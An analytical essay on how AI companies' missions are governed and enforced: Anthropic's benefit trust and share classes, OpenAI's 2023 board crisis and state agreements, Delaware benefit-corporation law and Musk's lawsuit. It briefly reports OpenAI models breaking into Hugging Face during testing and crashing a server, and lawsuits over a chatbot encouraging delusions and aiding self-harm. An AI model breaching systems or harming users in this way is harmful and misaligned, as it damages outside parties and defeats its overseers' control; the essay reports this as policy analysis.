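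A ranking doesn't give a company the advantages of having only one task, and someone still has to judge whether the risk is below the limit.

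## Boards and trusts that interpret the mission

In most companies, the board of directors decides what the mission requires in a particular case. Directors who have to weigh a model's risks against the harm a delay would cause could agree on every fact about the model and still vote differently. With a broader mission, the result depends more on who the directors are and who chose them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given much of shareholders' usual power over the board to mission guardians, meaning people or bodies with little or no financial stake who hold power over a company to protect its mission. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, call them "agents without principals" because they choose their own successors and answer to nobody else.

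### How Anthropic's trust works

When Anthropic introduced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said it expected AI to have very large effects on people who own none of its shares and never buy anything from it. The law lets a public benefit corporation's directors take these people into account, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a new kind of shareholder, with no money at stake, to choose some of the directors with the public in mind.

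The trust's purpose is the same as Anthropic's own, so the trustees also have to decide what "responsible" development and humanity's long-term benefit mean. Anthropic wanted them to concentrate on extreme events and didn't expect them to intervene in ordinary business. For example, it wanted them to make sure that its leaders had reasons to test future models for catastrophic risks before trying to be first to market.

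Anthropic has since gone public, selling shares at $83 each. They closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The main terms Anthropic proposed in October match those Zinner takes from the final prospectus, so they now apply. They divide power among five classes of shares.

| Holder | Shares | Votes | What can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | One Class T share | Elects a majority of the board, with a restriction on one seat | No expiry date, but others may be able to override the trust |
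| The seven founders, through a joint company | One Class F share | 50.1% of the general vote | Lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in the joint company for 90 days |
| The public, and the founders as ordinary owners | Class A | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Nothing while the Class F share exists |
| Employees other than the founders | Class E | Certain limited matters only | – |
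| Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Class N | None, except where the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unconnected buyer |

The trust has five seats for trustees, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed the prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. They choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the board's nominating committee.

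Anthropic's board has seven seats. The trust fills three by itself, as Ortutay reported, and shareholders fill another three in a general vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh director but needs the nominating committee's consent to appoint or remove that person. Ortutay expected the founders to control that committee. Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October, reports that Anthropic is using an exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

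Anthropic says that the trust elects a majority of the board, which is true only if the seventh director counts as the trust's. Suppose the trustees want to delay a model and the chief executive wants to release it. The trustees can't order a delay, because Anthropic's filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. They need four of the seven directors to agree with them. If the seventh director sides with the founders' three, the delay fails by four votes to three. Replacing the trust's own three directors wouldn't help, because they would already have voted for the delay. Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" for this reason.

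The founders can't win a vote without the seventh director either. When the two sides disagree about what the mission requires, the seventh director, whom both had to accept, will usually decide. This gives the trust a reason to nominate a moderate, and it means an empty seat could deadlock the board.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by loops, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, describes such a vacancy as of early October 2026. Jay Kreps, a director chosen by the trust, had resigned in May, and the trust had not replaced him. The trust had therefore chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and for about five months it had lacked the board majority it was meant to choose. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest.

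It is uncertain whether the trustees can also stop a decision directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. In the charter, loops found only a right to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trust's directors could then try to vote the action down.

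#### The founders' 50.1%

The founders' special share decides nearly everything shareholders vote on, apart from the trust's seats. It pays no dividends, and Anthropic cannot dilute it by issuing more stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders can't agree on how to use the share, its votes follow those of the public's shares.

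This gives the founders a much larger share of the votes than of the company. By Lichtenberg's figures, each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, and Anthropic's public benefit fund has 846.8 million, or about 5% of the company. The seven founders together therefore own about 10%. After giving away the 80% they have pledged, they would own about 2% but still have 50.1% of the general vote.

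The listing also ended investors' right to fill a board seat of their own. Anthropic created the seat in 2023 for its recent investors, so that their views would have direct representation "into the future". The trust and the general vote now fill all seven seats. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but their shares don't have a vote in general elections.

This arrangement reduces the threat to the mission from stock market pressure but increases the risk from the founders' own judgement. The founders could sincerely misjudge what benefits humanity, and outside shareholders can't outvote them on the three seats they control. Gadinis thinks publicity may be as strong a check as anything in the charter, because a listed company has to publish more and answer more questions.

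#### Changing or ending the trust's powers

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and made it possible to change. It expected most amendments to have the agreement of the trustees and either the board or the other shareholders. But it included "failsafe" provisions, which let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power over more board seats.

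Anthropic did not say how large these supermajorities were. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The trust would be much weaker if shareholders could abolish it with 60% of the votes than if they needed 95%.

The charter that loops examined in October 2026 had no provision for overriding the trust, and converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent. The power to override had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public, and loops called on Anthropic to publish it.

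Mowshowitz read the October filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. This would explain why Anthropic created a class of employee shares that carries votes on a few matters but no economic rights. If he is right, people inside the company now hold a power that the 2023 announcement had given to shareholders in general. Outside investors may have lost that power. They have at most 49.9% of the general vote, so if the required supermajority is a share of that vote, they can't reach it without the founders.

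The balance will change again when the founders leave. Once their special share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of directors, each serving three years, so a hostile buyer would need more than one election to replace most of them. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone who isn't bound by the mission. KSL reports that directors would still have to follow "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose", although someone would have to interpret them.

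### From alignment research to central banking

A group that chooses its own members can change how it interprets a broad purpose without changing the text. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. By July 2026, only one of them, Neil Buddy Shah, was still a trustee. *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, a Chinese financial report by 杨, listed the trustees that month, and Lichtenberg listed them in October.

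| Trustee | Background | 2023 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Global health; charity evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | Yes | | |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | Yes | | |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of Evidence Action, a global health charity | Yes | | |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity | Yes | | |
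| Richard Fontaine | Head of a national security think tank | | Yes | Yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | | Yes | |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics; former head of the US central bank | | Yes | Yes |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics; scientific advice on national security | | | Yes |

The first trustees came mostly from AI safety and from charities that try to measure how much good they do. Their successors know more about governments. According to Anthropic, Shah said when Cuéllar joined that AI was changing the balance of power between countries and that the trust needed people who understood this. Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment on 9 July, and Daniela Amodei said his judgement would help the company anticipate AI's effects on workers and economies.

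These are sensible reasons for a company with a broad purpose. Anthropic's most public dispute of 2026 was with the Pentagon, and experience at a health charity or an alignment laboratory would not have prepared a trustee for it. Bernanke also has unusually relevant experience of weighing public goals against each other, because American law requires the central bank to pursue both high employment and stable prices. He had to weigh them during the 2008 financial crisis, with poor information and very little time.

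The trust has lost its only alignment researcher, Christiano. He helped develop the method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their answers, so he could have noticed which test was missing from a report on a dangerous model. Trustees without this background have to rely more on explanations from Anthropic's staff, and even careful trustees would find it hard to ask for a test they did not know about.

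The directors don't obviously make up for the trustees' limited understanding of the tests. The trustees arguably don't need that understanding themselves, because their job is to choose directors who have it. KSL reported that the board's safety and risk committee consisted of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan must have a great deal of valuable experience in deciding whether a risky product is safe enough to sell. But the director who knows most about AI is probably Dario Amodei, the chief executive whom the others are supposed to supervise.

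Stubbs may restore some technical skill to the trust. He helped discover that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, and he advised part of Harvard on generative AI until October. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026) notes that he helped secure Harvard's access to Claude and other models in this role. As a physicist, he can probably tell a good experiment from a bad one in an unfamiliar field, but he would need time to learn how AI systems fail.

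Mowshowitz thinks the trust still looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. If safety were the trust's only purpose, it would be harder to justify having no alignment researcher in any of its five seats. Under Anthropic's broader purpose, an economist, a lawyer and a safety researcher are all qualified, and the trustees can reasonably choose whichever seems most useful that year. The simplest remedy would be to reserve one or two seats for people who have worked on AI safety, and the trust had an empty seat at the time of the listing.

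### OpenAI in November 2023

Anthropic's trustees have never publicly removed a director over the mission. But on 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit voted to dismiss Sam Altman, who was also a director. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole business at the time. Its directors chose their own successors and had a duty to OpenAI's mission, not to its investors.

In its statement, the board said that Altman had made its job harder by not being "consistently candid" with it, but gave no examples. Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, had offered to hire them. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed the employees' letter. Altman was chief executive again within five days. He later regained his seat on the board, and all but one of the directors who had served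 with him left.

The directors could not explain what Altman had done that was bad enough to justify the risk to the company. In 2024, Helen Toner, one of the four, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These complaints are serious, and might have persuaded some employees if the board had made them on the first day.

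OpenAI's mission made the board's explanation harder. Almost any failing in a chief executive could be bad for humanity if the company is building technology that could transform the world, so the staff learned very little from an appeal to the mission. Toner also reportedly told executives that the destruction of the company could be consistent with its mission. This interpretation was defensible, since the mission was about humanity and didn't require OpenAI to survive, but it gave employees, whose jobs and shares were at stake, strong reason to oppose the board.

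The directors also could not enforce their decision. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned the dismissal, but the company depended on its employees, who could take other jobs, and on Microsoft's money and computers. A replacement chief executive would have had the company's name and contracts but perhaps only a few dozen employees.

It isn't certain that the episode was about the mission. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed it for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It found that they had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Fried and Reiter write that the directors acted "apparently at least in part" out of loyalty to the mission.

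OpenAI tried to reduce its nonprofit board's power in 2025 but found it difficult because Delaware and California regulate the nonprofit. The resulting agreement gives OpenAI's directors a narrower duty on questions of safety. Fried doubts the agreement will last. He told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the states' attorneys general to change the agreement.

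### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream company known for its progressive politics. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two sides agreed to give it its own board, controlled by independent directors who chose their own successors. These directors could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's "social mission" and "brand integrity", while Unilever kept control of finance and operations.

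For about two decades the two sides settled their disagreements in private. Then in July 2021 the independent directors, led by Anuradha Mittal, announced over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli manufacturer's licence, because they thought the sales were inconsistent with the social mission. Several American states sold their Unilever securities, others boycotted the company, and an activist investor intervened. There were lawsuits in the United States and Israel, three of them between Unilever and the directors. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth, and its chief executive resigned.

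Ben & Jerry's directors tried to stop an Israeli manufacturer from selling the company's ice cream, but their attempt led Unilever in 2022 to give the manufacturer everything it needed to sell it permanently. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They see the same result at OpenAI, where the attempt to remove Altman almost destroyed the company, left him in charge and was followed by the departure of its most safety-minded researchers, some of whom founded competitors.

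Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little, gradually giving way because the company needs investors' money and its staff own shares. Fried and Reiter accept that this could happen, but think that guardians may also do too much. Investors can't dismiss them, and nobody can tie their pay to results, because benefit to society is too open-ended to measure. They can therefore take very large risks with other people's money and lose nothing themselves if they fail.

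Fried and Reiter know of only three companies that have combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with those investors' interests. Bosch and Patagonia have mission guardians but no profit-seeking investors. Foundations or trusts also control Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but their missions mostly fit with making money. Fried and Reiter also say they don't know whether society would be better off without OpenAI's guardians, since AI could threaten humanity.

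### Whether a narrower mandate would have helped

A narrower mission probably would have prevented the dispute at Ben & Jerry's. If the 2000 agreement had limited the directors to wages, farming methods and ingredients, Mittal and her colleagues would have had no authority over a licence in Israel, and Unilever could have ignored them with little risk. The agreement would also have had to define "brand integrity" tightly, because the directors relied on that phrase as well. But the company was famous for taking political positions, so a board with such limited authority could not have protected much of what the founders wanted to keep.

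An OpenAI board whose only task was keeping AI safe would still have needed accurate information from the chief executive, perhaps more urgently than a board with ten tasks. If it thought he was withholding information, it would have had at least as strong a reason to dismiss him as the actual board did. A narrow mandate might have forced the directors to name a specific danger, which the staff could have judged more easily than a general loss of trust. If the directors had none to name, they might have waited. But the employees would have had the same shares and the same job offer from Microsoft, so even a well-explained dismissal might have failed.

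Fried and Reiter's theory also only partly supports narrow missions. It attributes the trouble at their three companies to a conflict between the guardians' aims and the investors', and a narrow aim can make that conflict very sharp. Directors who care only about safety could decide that the company should never release its best model. A narrow mandate would answer the complaint about incentives only if someone could measure how well the guardians fulfilled it, and safety is hard to measure.

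### The case against Fried and Reiter's reading

Both of Fried and Reiter's examples of failure ended when others overpowered the guardians. Unilever found a way around the directors' decision, and OpenAI's employees and largest investor forced its board to give in. Stronger guardians would have ended the Israeli licence and kept Altman out. One could conclude that the guardians had too little power, which is closer to the usual criticism than to Fried and Reiter's. Fried and Reiter could reply that guardians should know how much power they have before they start a conflict. The worst arrangement may be one that lets guardians do great damage but not get what they want, and both boards were in roughly that position.

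The record at Ben & Jerry's is also better than one disastrous dispute suggests. The board had existed for about 21 years by then, and disagreements settled in private leave little evidence of who won. If the directors quietly protected wages or ingredients in those years, those successes should count too. Fried and Reiter accept that such guardians might work well for long periods, even indefinitely.

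It is harder still to say that OpenAI's board achieved the opposite of its mission to benefit humanity, because nobody knows whether Altman's return left humanity better or worse off. Some of the researchers who left now work on safety elsewhere, as Sutskever does. Their departure would clearly have been a failure if OpenAI had cared only about its own success, but it might even help a mission as broad as OpenAI's. When a mission is this vague, it is hard to prove that its guardians failed or that they succeeded.

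Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes. That is a reason to check his account of the facts against the other side's, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Who can dismiss the guardians now

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because a supermajority of its investors could dismiss the trustees. They call this a "kill switch" and admit that it reduces the trust's power to protect the public as well as its power to harm investors. They published their paper in May 2026, five months before Anthropic's filing described the founders' special share.

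A kill switch that the founders and employees control would still restrain trustees who behaved like the directors of Ben & Jerry's, because the founders would have a great deal to lose. But it would protect outside investors only when the founders agreed with them. It would also weaken the trust when the trustees and founders disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, which is when the public might need the trust most. The trustees would have to persuade a seventh director whom the founders had accepted, knowing that the founders might be able to overrule the trust if enough employees supported them.

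## What the law requires of a stated purpose and who can enforce it

Anthropic's trustees, founders and directors can restrain one another, but if they all neglected the company's mission, someone else would have to sue them. Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, and Delaware lets very few people bring such a case. The rules are in a short part of the Delaware Code, *Public Benefit Corporations*, which adds to ordinary company law.

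### The duty to balance

A Delaware PBC has to name "one or more specific public benefits" in its certificate of incorporation, but in practice the benefit need not be very specific. It can be any positive effect, or reduction of a harmful one, on a group or interest other than the shareholders. Delaware has accepted certificates that name humanity as the beneficiary.

The directors must balance this benefit against the interests of shareholders and of the people the company affects, but the law does not specify how much weight each should get. A board could favor safety in almost every close decision, or favor profit instead, and still claim to have struck a balance.

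Courts will rarely second-guess either board. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflicting personal interest and avoid decisions that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Suppose a board reads a careful report on a new model's dangers and votes to release it anyway. A judge would apply those three tests without deciding whether the release was good for humanity. A board that read the same report and delayed the model for a year would get the same protection.

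Owning shares isn't by itself a conflict of interest, unless it would be in an ordinary company. Dario Amodei has about 240 million shares in Anthropic, worth about $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November, and he could still vote on whether to release a profitable model. If directors without a conflict get the balance wrong, the law doesn't treat their mistake as bad faith or disloyalty unless the certificate provides otherwise. Delaware companies can excuse directors from paying damages for most mistakes, but not for bad faith or disloyalty, so a successful plaintiff might get a court order changing the decision but probably no money from the directors.

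### Who can complain

At least every two years, a PBC must give its shareholders a statement about its public benefit. The statement covers the board's objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts measured against those standards and an assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and standards, and because outside certification is optional, it can assess the company's performance itself. The company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Anthropic now has public shareholders, so its statements will presumably become public.

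Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

A stock market listing makes a mission much easier to enforce at companies of this size, though it may also increase the pressure for profit. OpenAI valued itself at $852 billion in March 2026, according to ABC News (2026), so 2% would be worth about $17 billion. If it sold shares to the public, the threshold would fall to $2 million. It took steps towards a listing in June but did not decide on a date. At Anthropic, about 22,500 shares were enough to meet the threshold at the price on 20 November. A wealthy activist could afford that, but the usual rules for shareholder suits still apply, including one that generally requires plaintiffs to have owned shares when the directors made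 the decision they are challenging.

People who own no shares can't sue under this law, even if the company promised to benefit them. A translator who lost her job to Claude couldn't sue Anthropic for neglecting humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder with $2 million in stock might care about her, but might equally sue because the directors had been too cautious and lost sales, a complaint the duty to balance also covers.

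### A vague promise and a specific one

Suppose a company releases a model without running a well-known test of whether it helps people make biological weapons. If the company's only commitment is to benefit humanity, an auditor judging whether the release broke that commitment would need a definition of benefit, a way to weigh the people the model helps against those it endangers, and an estimate of what would have happened without the release. Two honest auditors could easily disagree. A judge would probably avoid the question and ask only whether the directors were informed and acted reasonably.

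Suppose the company had promised not to release any model until an outside laboratory had run that test and the model had scored below a published limit. To check compliance, the auditor would need the release date, the test date and the score. Since there was no test, the auditor could find that the company broke its promise without deciding whether the model did more good than harm.

The legal effect of a promise also depends on where the company puts it. If the promise is only part of the stated public benefit, the directors can still balance it against shareholders' interests. A separate clause in the certificate could limit the directors' power, and a contract could give an outsider the right to enforce the promise, but a blog post would usually have neither effect.

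Companies may promise less when somebody can hold them to it. California's SB 53 allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), the group that protested against OpenAI's restructuring, compared the framework OpenAI wrote under that law in May 2026 with its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework. In the voluntary framework, OpenAI promises to stop developing a model further once it reaches critical capabilities in certain dangerous fields, and to work with outside testers. The enforceable framework omits the promise to stop and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outsiders. The group has campaigned against OpenAI for some time, but anyone can compare the two documents.

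A specific promise can also fail to cover the danger that arises. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing them, so a promise about release would not have applied. Tests also go out of date, and a company can train a model to pass one. A broad purpose gives directors a reason to act on dangers that nobody foresaw. A company could sensibly have both, as long as it can't use the broad purpose to excuse breaking the specific promise.

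### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI's restructuring plan of December 2024 would have left its nonprofit with only a minority shareholder's powers over the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could intervene because they supervise charities. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Charity law gives those beneficiaries a representative who can go to court, which the PBC statute doesn't.

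Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings began her review in October 2024 and worked with California Attorney General Rob Bonta. A year later, both agreed not to object to a revised plan in return for about 20 commitments. The most important, in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), requires directors of the for-profit company to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", and not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Directors balance interests on all other issues as they ordinarily would in a PBC.

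The agreement doesn't define safety and security issues precisely. The rule covers issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", including everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee does in that role. The committee oversees safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". This is slightly circular, since an issue seems to count as a safety issue partly because the committee deals with it. The committee's full powers are in a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published.

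The committee can require changes to a model or stop its release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. He may still attend the company's board meetings and see the papers given to its directors.

Bonta's office can also meet OpenAI's senior company staff every quarter, or more often if needed, and members of the nonprofit's strategy committee twice a year. OpenAI has to give it timely information about its operations and progress towards the mission. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control, and must pay for experts to help the attorney general review the change. The agreement doesn't let the attorney general veto the change, but either side can take a dispute to a San Francisco court. OpenAI can't end the agreement without California's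 written consent.

Not For Private Gain assessed each commitment in September 2026. The table lists some of its verdicts and the information an outsider would need to reach them.

| Commitment | What an outsider needs to know | Verdict in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California | Their addresses | Compliant |
| Within a year, have a second director who serves only the nonprofit | The members of both boards | Not done yet; due in late October |
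| Publish a report on the mission at least once a year | Whether a report exists | None yet; first one due soon |
| Let the committee halt releases | Whether it has used its power | Compliant, on Kolter's testimony |
| Have a majority of independent directors | Which interests could compromise a director's judgement | "Potentially noncompliant" |
| Consider only the mission on safety and security | What the directors considered, and what counts as safety | "Potentially noncompliant" |

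The critics could quickly answer the questions about addresses, board members and reports. But they had to infer what directors were thinking from OpenAI's safety incidents. Those incidents are much weaker evidence, because a board could ignore profit completely and still make a terrible mistake.

### A narrow duty inside a broad purpose

This design improves on ordinary PBC status because directors no longer have to weigh a dangerous release against shareholders' returns, and the attorneys general can go to court if the nonprofit's directors fail in their duties. There is some evidence that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested model delays twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody at the company had resisted. The public doesn't know which models he meant or how long the delays were, so it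 is hard to tell whether they hurt OpenAI much.

But directors who ignore profit still have to apply OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A director could obey the rule and still vote for an early release because the model would help doctors. Directors might even argue that OpenAI needs the revenue to pursue its mission, and the agreement doesn't clearly forbid considering money for that reason. The rule would be stronger if it gave directors a separate safety goal, such as a maximum acceptable risk of catastrophe.

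What counts as "safety and security" could matter just as much. Not For Private Gain regretted in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the rule didn't explicitly cover lobbying. OpenAI's directors could therefore weigh shareholders' interests when deciding whether to oppose a safety law, even though the law might affect safety more than any single release. The group has also asked whether the committee reviewed the Pentagon contract. If company managers decide in practice which questions reach the committee, they can narrow the duty without changing its wording.

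The people applying the rule have mixed incentives too. Apart from Kolter, everyone on the nonprofit's board in September 2026 also sat on the company's board, so most directors had to oversee themselves. The nonprofit holds a warrant that will give it more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which may encourage it to favour speed. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), a CalMatters report, says that OpenAI did not answer a request for details of how it would keep the nonprofit independent.

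The Hugging Face incident exposed a more basic limit of the mission-only rule. The rule applies to directors, and many of the decisions that make a model dangerous never reach a board. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the company's cybersecurity tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. Staff resumed testing on 7 July, three days after the agents had crashed an internal server. It is not public whether the committee knew about any of this. Its members serve part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any staff of their own.

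A narrow duty is still a good addition to a broad purpose. OpenAI could improve this one cheaply by publishing the committee's powers, specifying which decisions must go to it and hiring a few people to work for it full-time.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk tried to enforce OpenAI's mission himself in court. He had helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, then left its board in 2018 after the other founders refused to give him control. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Two claims against them went to trial. For the first, breach of charitable trust, Musk alleged that they had used charitable assets for something other than the charity's purpose. For the second, unjust enrichment, he alleged that they had profited unfairly from this. In a third claim, he accused Microsoft of helping.

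Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, dismantle the for-profit business, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion. His lawyers argued that the defendants had turned the nonprofit into a "shell" by moving its staff and intellectual property into the business. OpenAI replied that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary, that his donations came with no conditions and that he was trying to damage a competitor, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

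After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The time limit was three years (Fortune, 2026). The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed and dismissed the claims, saying substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to the verdict form reproduced by The Decoder (2026). Nobody decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had broken one or whether the for-profit business served humanity. The jury also left open OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", based on Musk's attempts to hire its staff for a rival, and the claim against Microsoft, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Altman and Brockman won the case without a court approving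 what they did with the mission.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and nearby states. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that in late May his lawyers were preparing the appeal and a possible second phase of the case on competition law. The trial had covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, and Local News Matters reported that his lawyer would ask to appeal without waiting for the rest. The judge suggested that Musk would struggle to win. Appeal courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and when Musk knew enough to sue is largely a factual question.

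Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for a broad mission because it can be hard to say when the mission was breached. OpenAI set up its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and took $13 billion from Microsoft between then and 2023, but it isn't obvious when, if ever, this stopped benefiting humanity. A donor who sued in 2019 might have had little to complain about, while one who waited until the change was unmistakable could be too late. If OpenAI had instead promised never to take outside investment, the date of the breach would have been clear. Delay is usually less of an obstacle for state attorneys general, and California reserved its rights when it signed its agreement with OpenAI.

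A lawyer quoted by California Insider advised founders who want a binding purpose to put it "somewhere signed or in a state filing" and not rely on early emails. This is good advice, but OpenAI's mission was already in its certificate, and Musk still lost because of when he sued. The trial did make more information public, including Kolter's testimony about the delayed models, which came months before OpenAI's first report on its mission was due.

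### Nevada and Delaware

Musk's AI company, xAI, had given up its status as a Nevada benefit corporation, so it had no public purpose in law while he was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own.

Nevada's law follows a model that many American states have adopted. Every benefit corporation there has the same general purpose, a material positive impact on society and the environment, and must assess its impact against an outside standard. Delaware lets a company choose its own benefit and makes outside standards optional. Nevada requires directors to consider how their decisions affect specified groups, including workers, customers and the local community, while Delaware requires them to balance three interests. Nevada also requires a report every year, compared with every two years in Delaware.

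Nevada's statute requires more reporting and the use of an outside standard, while Delaware's allows a more precise promise. A precise promise could be more useful for an AI company, because a general standard for social and environmental impact may have little to do with whether a model is safe. Neither state lets members of the public sue merely because they were supposed to benefit.

xAI also shows how little the status means if a company can give it up. It had been a benefit corporation for only about 13 months and needed no outsider's permission to stop. Under its new name, SpaceXAI, the company was still pursuing OpenAI over competition law in September 2026, as Law360's *OpenAI Wants To See Details Of SpaceXAI's Deal With Apple* records. Delaware's PBC rules set no special vote for leaving either. OpenAI has less freedom because the nonprofit must approve any change to the company's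 mission, after giving the attorneys general notice.

### Liability without a mission

Most of the legal pressure on OpenAI in late 2026 concerns safety, not whether it kept to its purpose. Florida sued it in June, and eight more state attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. The complaints describe a chatbot that encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes helped with suicide or violence, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026). OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". California sued on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face, which the state calls a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

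These states have to show that OpenAI broke laws that apply to any company, with or without a mission. They don't need to own shares or prove that OpenAI abandoned its mission to benefit humanity. Safe Superintelligence's single aim would likewise be no defence if it sold a chatbot that harmed children.

In its agreement with California, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers. It could keep that promise by taking a few modest steps and still lose the states' cases. Ordinary law can therefore require more than the mission agreement does, even on a subject both cover.

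A company's statements can still matter in such a case. If it advertised that a chatbot would never discuss methods of suicide with a child, and the chatbot did, the advertisement would be evidence of deception. A court would probably treat "we benefit humanity" as too vague to deceive anyone. Lawyers may therefore advise companies to keep their safety promises general, which would also make their missions harder to enforce.

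A major weakness of liability is that courts usually impose it after the harm. A court can order a company to compensate a family, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people. Directors who take a purpose seriously can stop a release before anyone has a legal claim, and OpenAI's committee has that power.

### Whether PBC status is a false signal

OpenAI tells the public that a PBC, "unlike a conventional corporation", has to advance its stated mission and consider everyone's interests. This fairly describes the directors' duty, but a reader could easily think that the public can enforce it. Critics can reasonably call PBC status a false signal, because it makes a company look bound to the public when only its shareholders can sue, its directors set their own standards, and almost any informed decision satisfies the duty.

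Defenders reply that the status is meant to free directors who want to be careful. Suppose a board delays a model for six months and the company loses $3 billion in sales. Shareholders could sue, but the directors could answer that Delaware law required them to weigh the interests of people the model might hurt, and they wouldn't have to pretend that the delay would make more money in the end.

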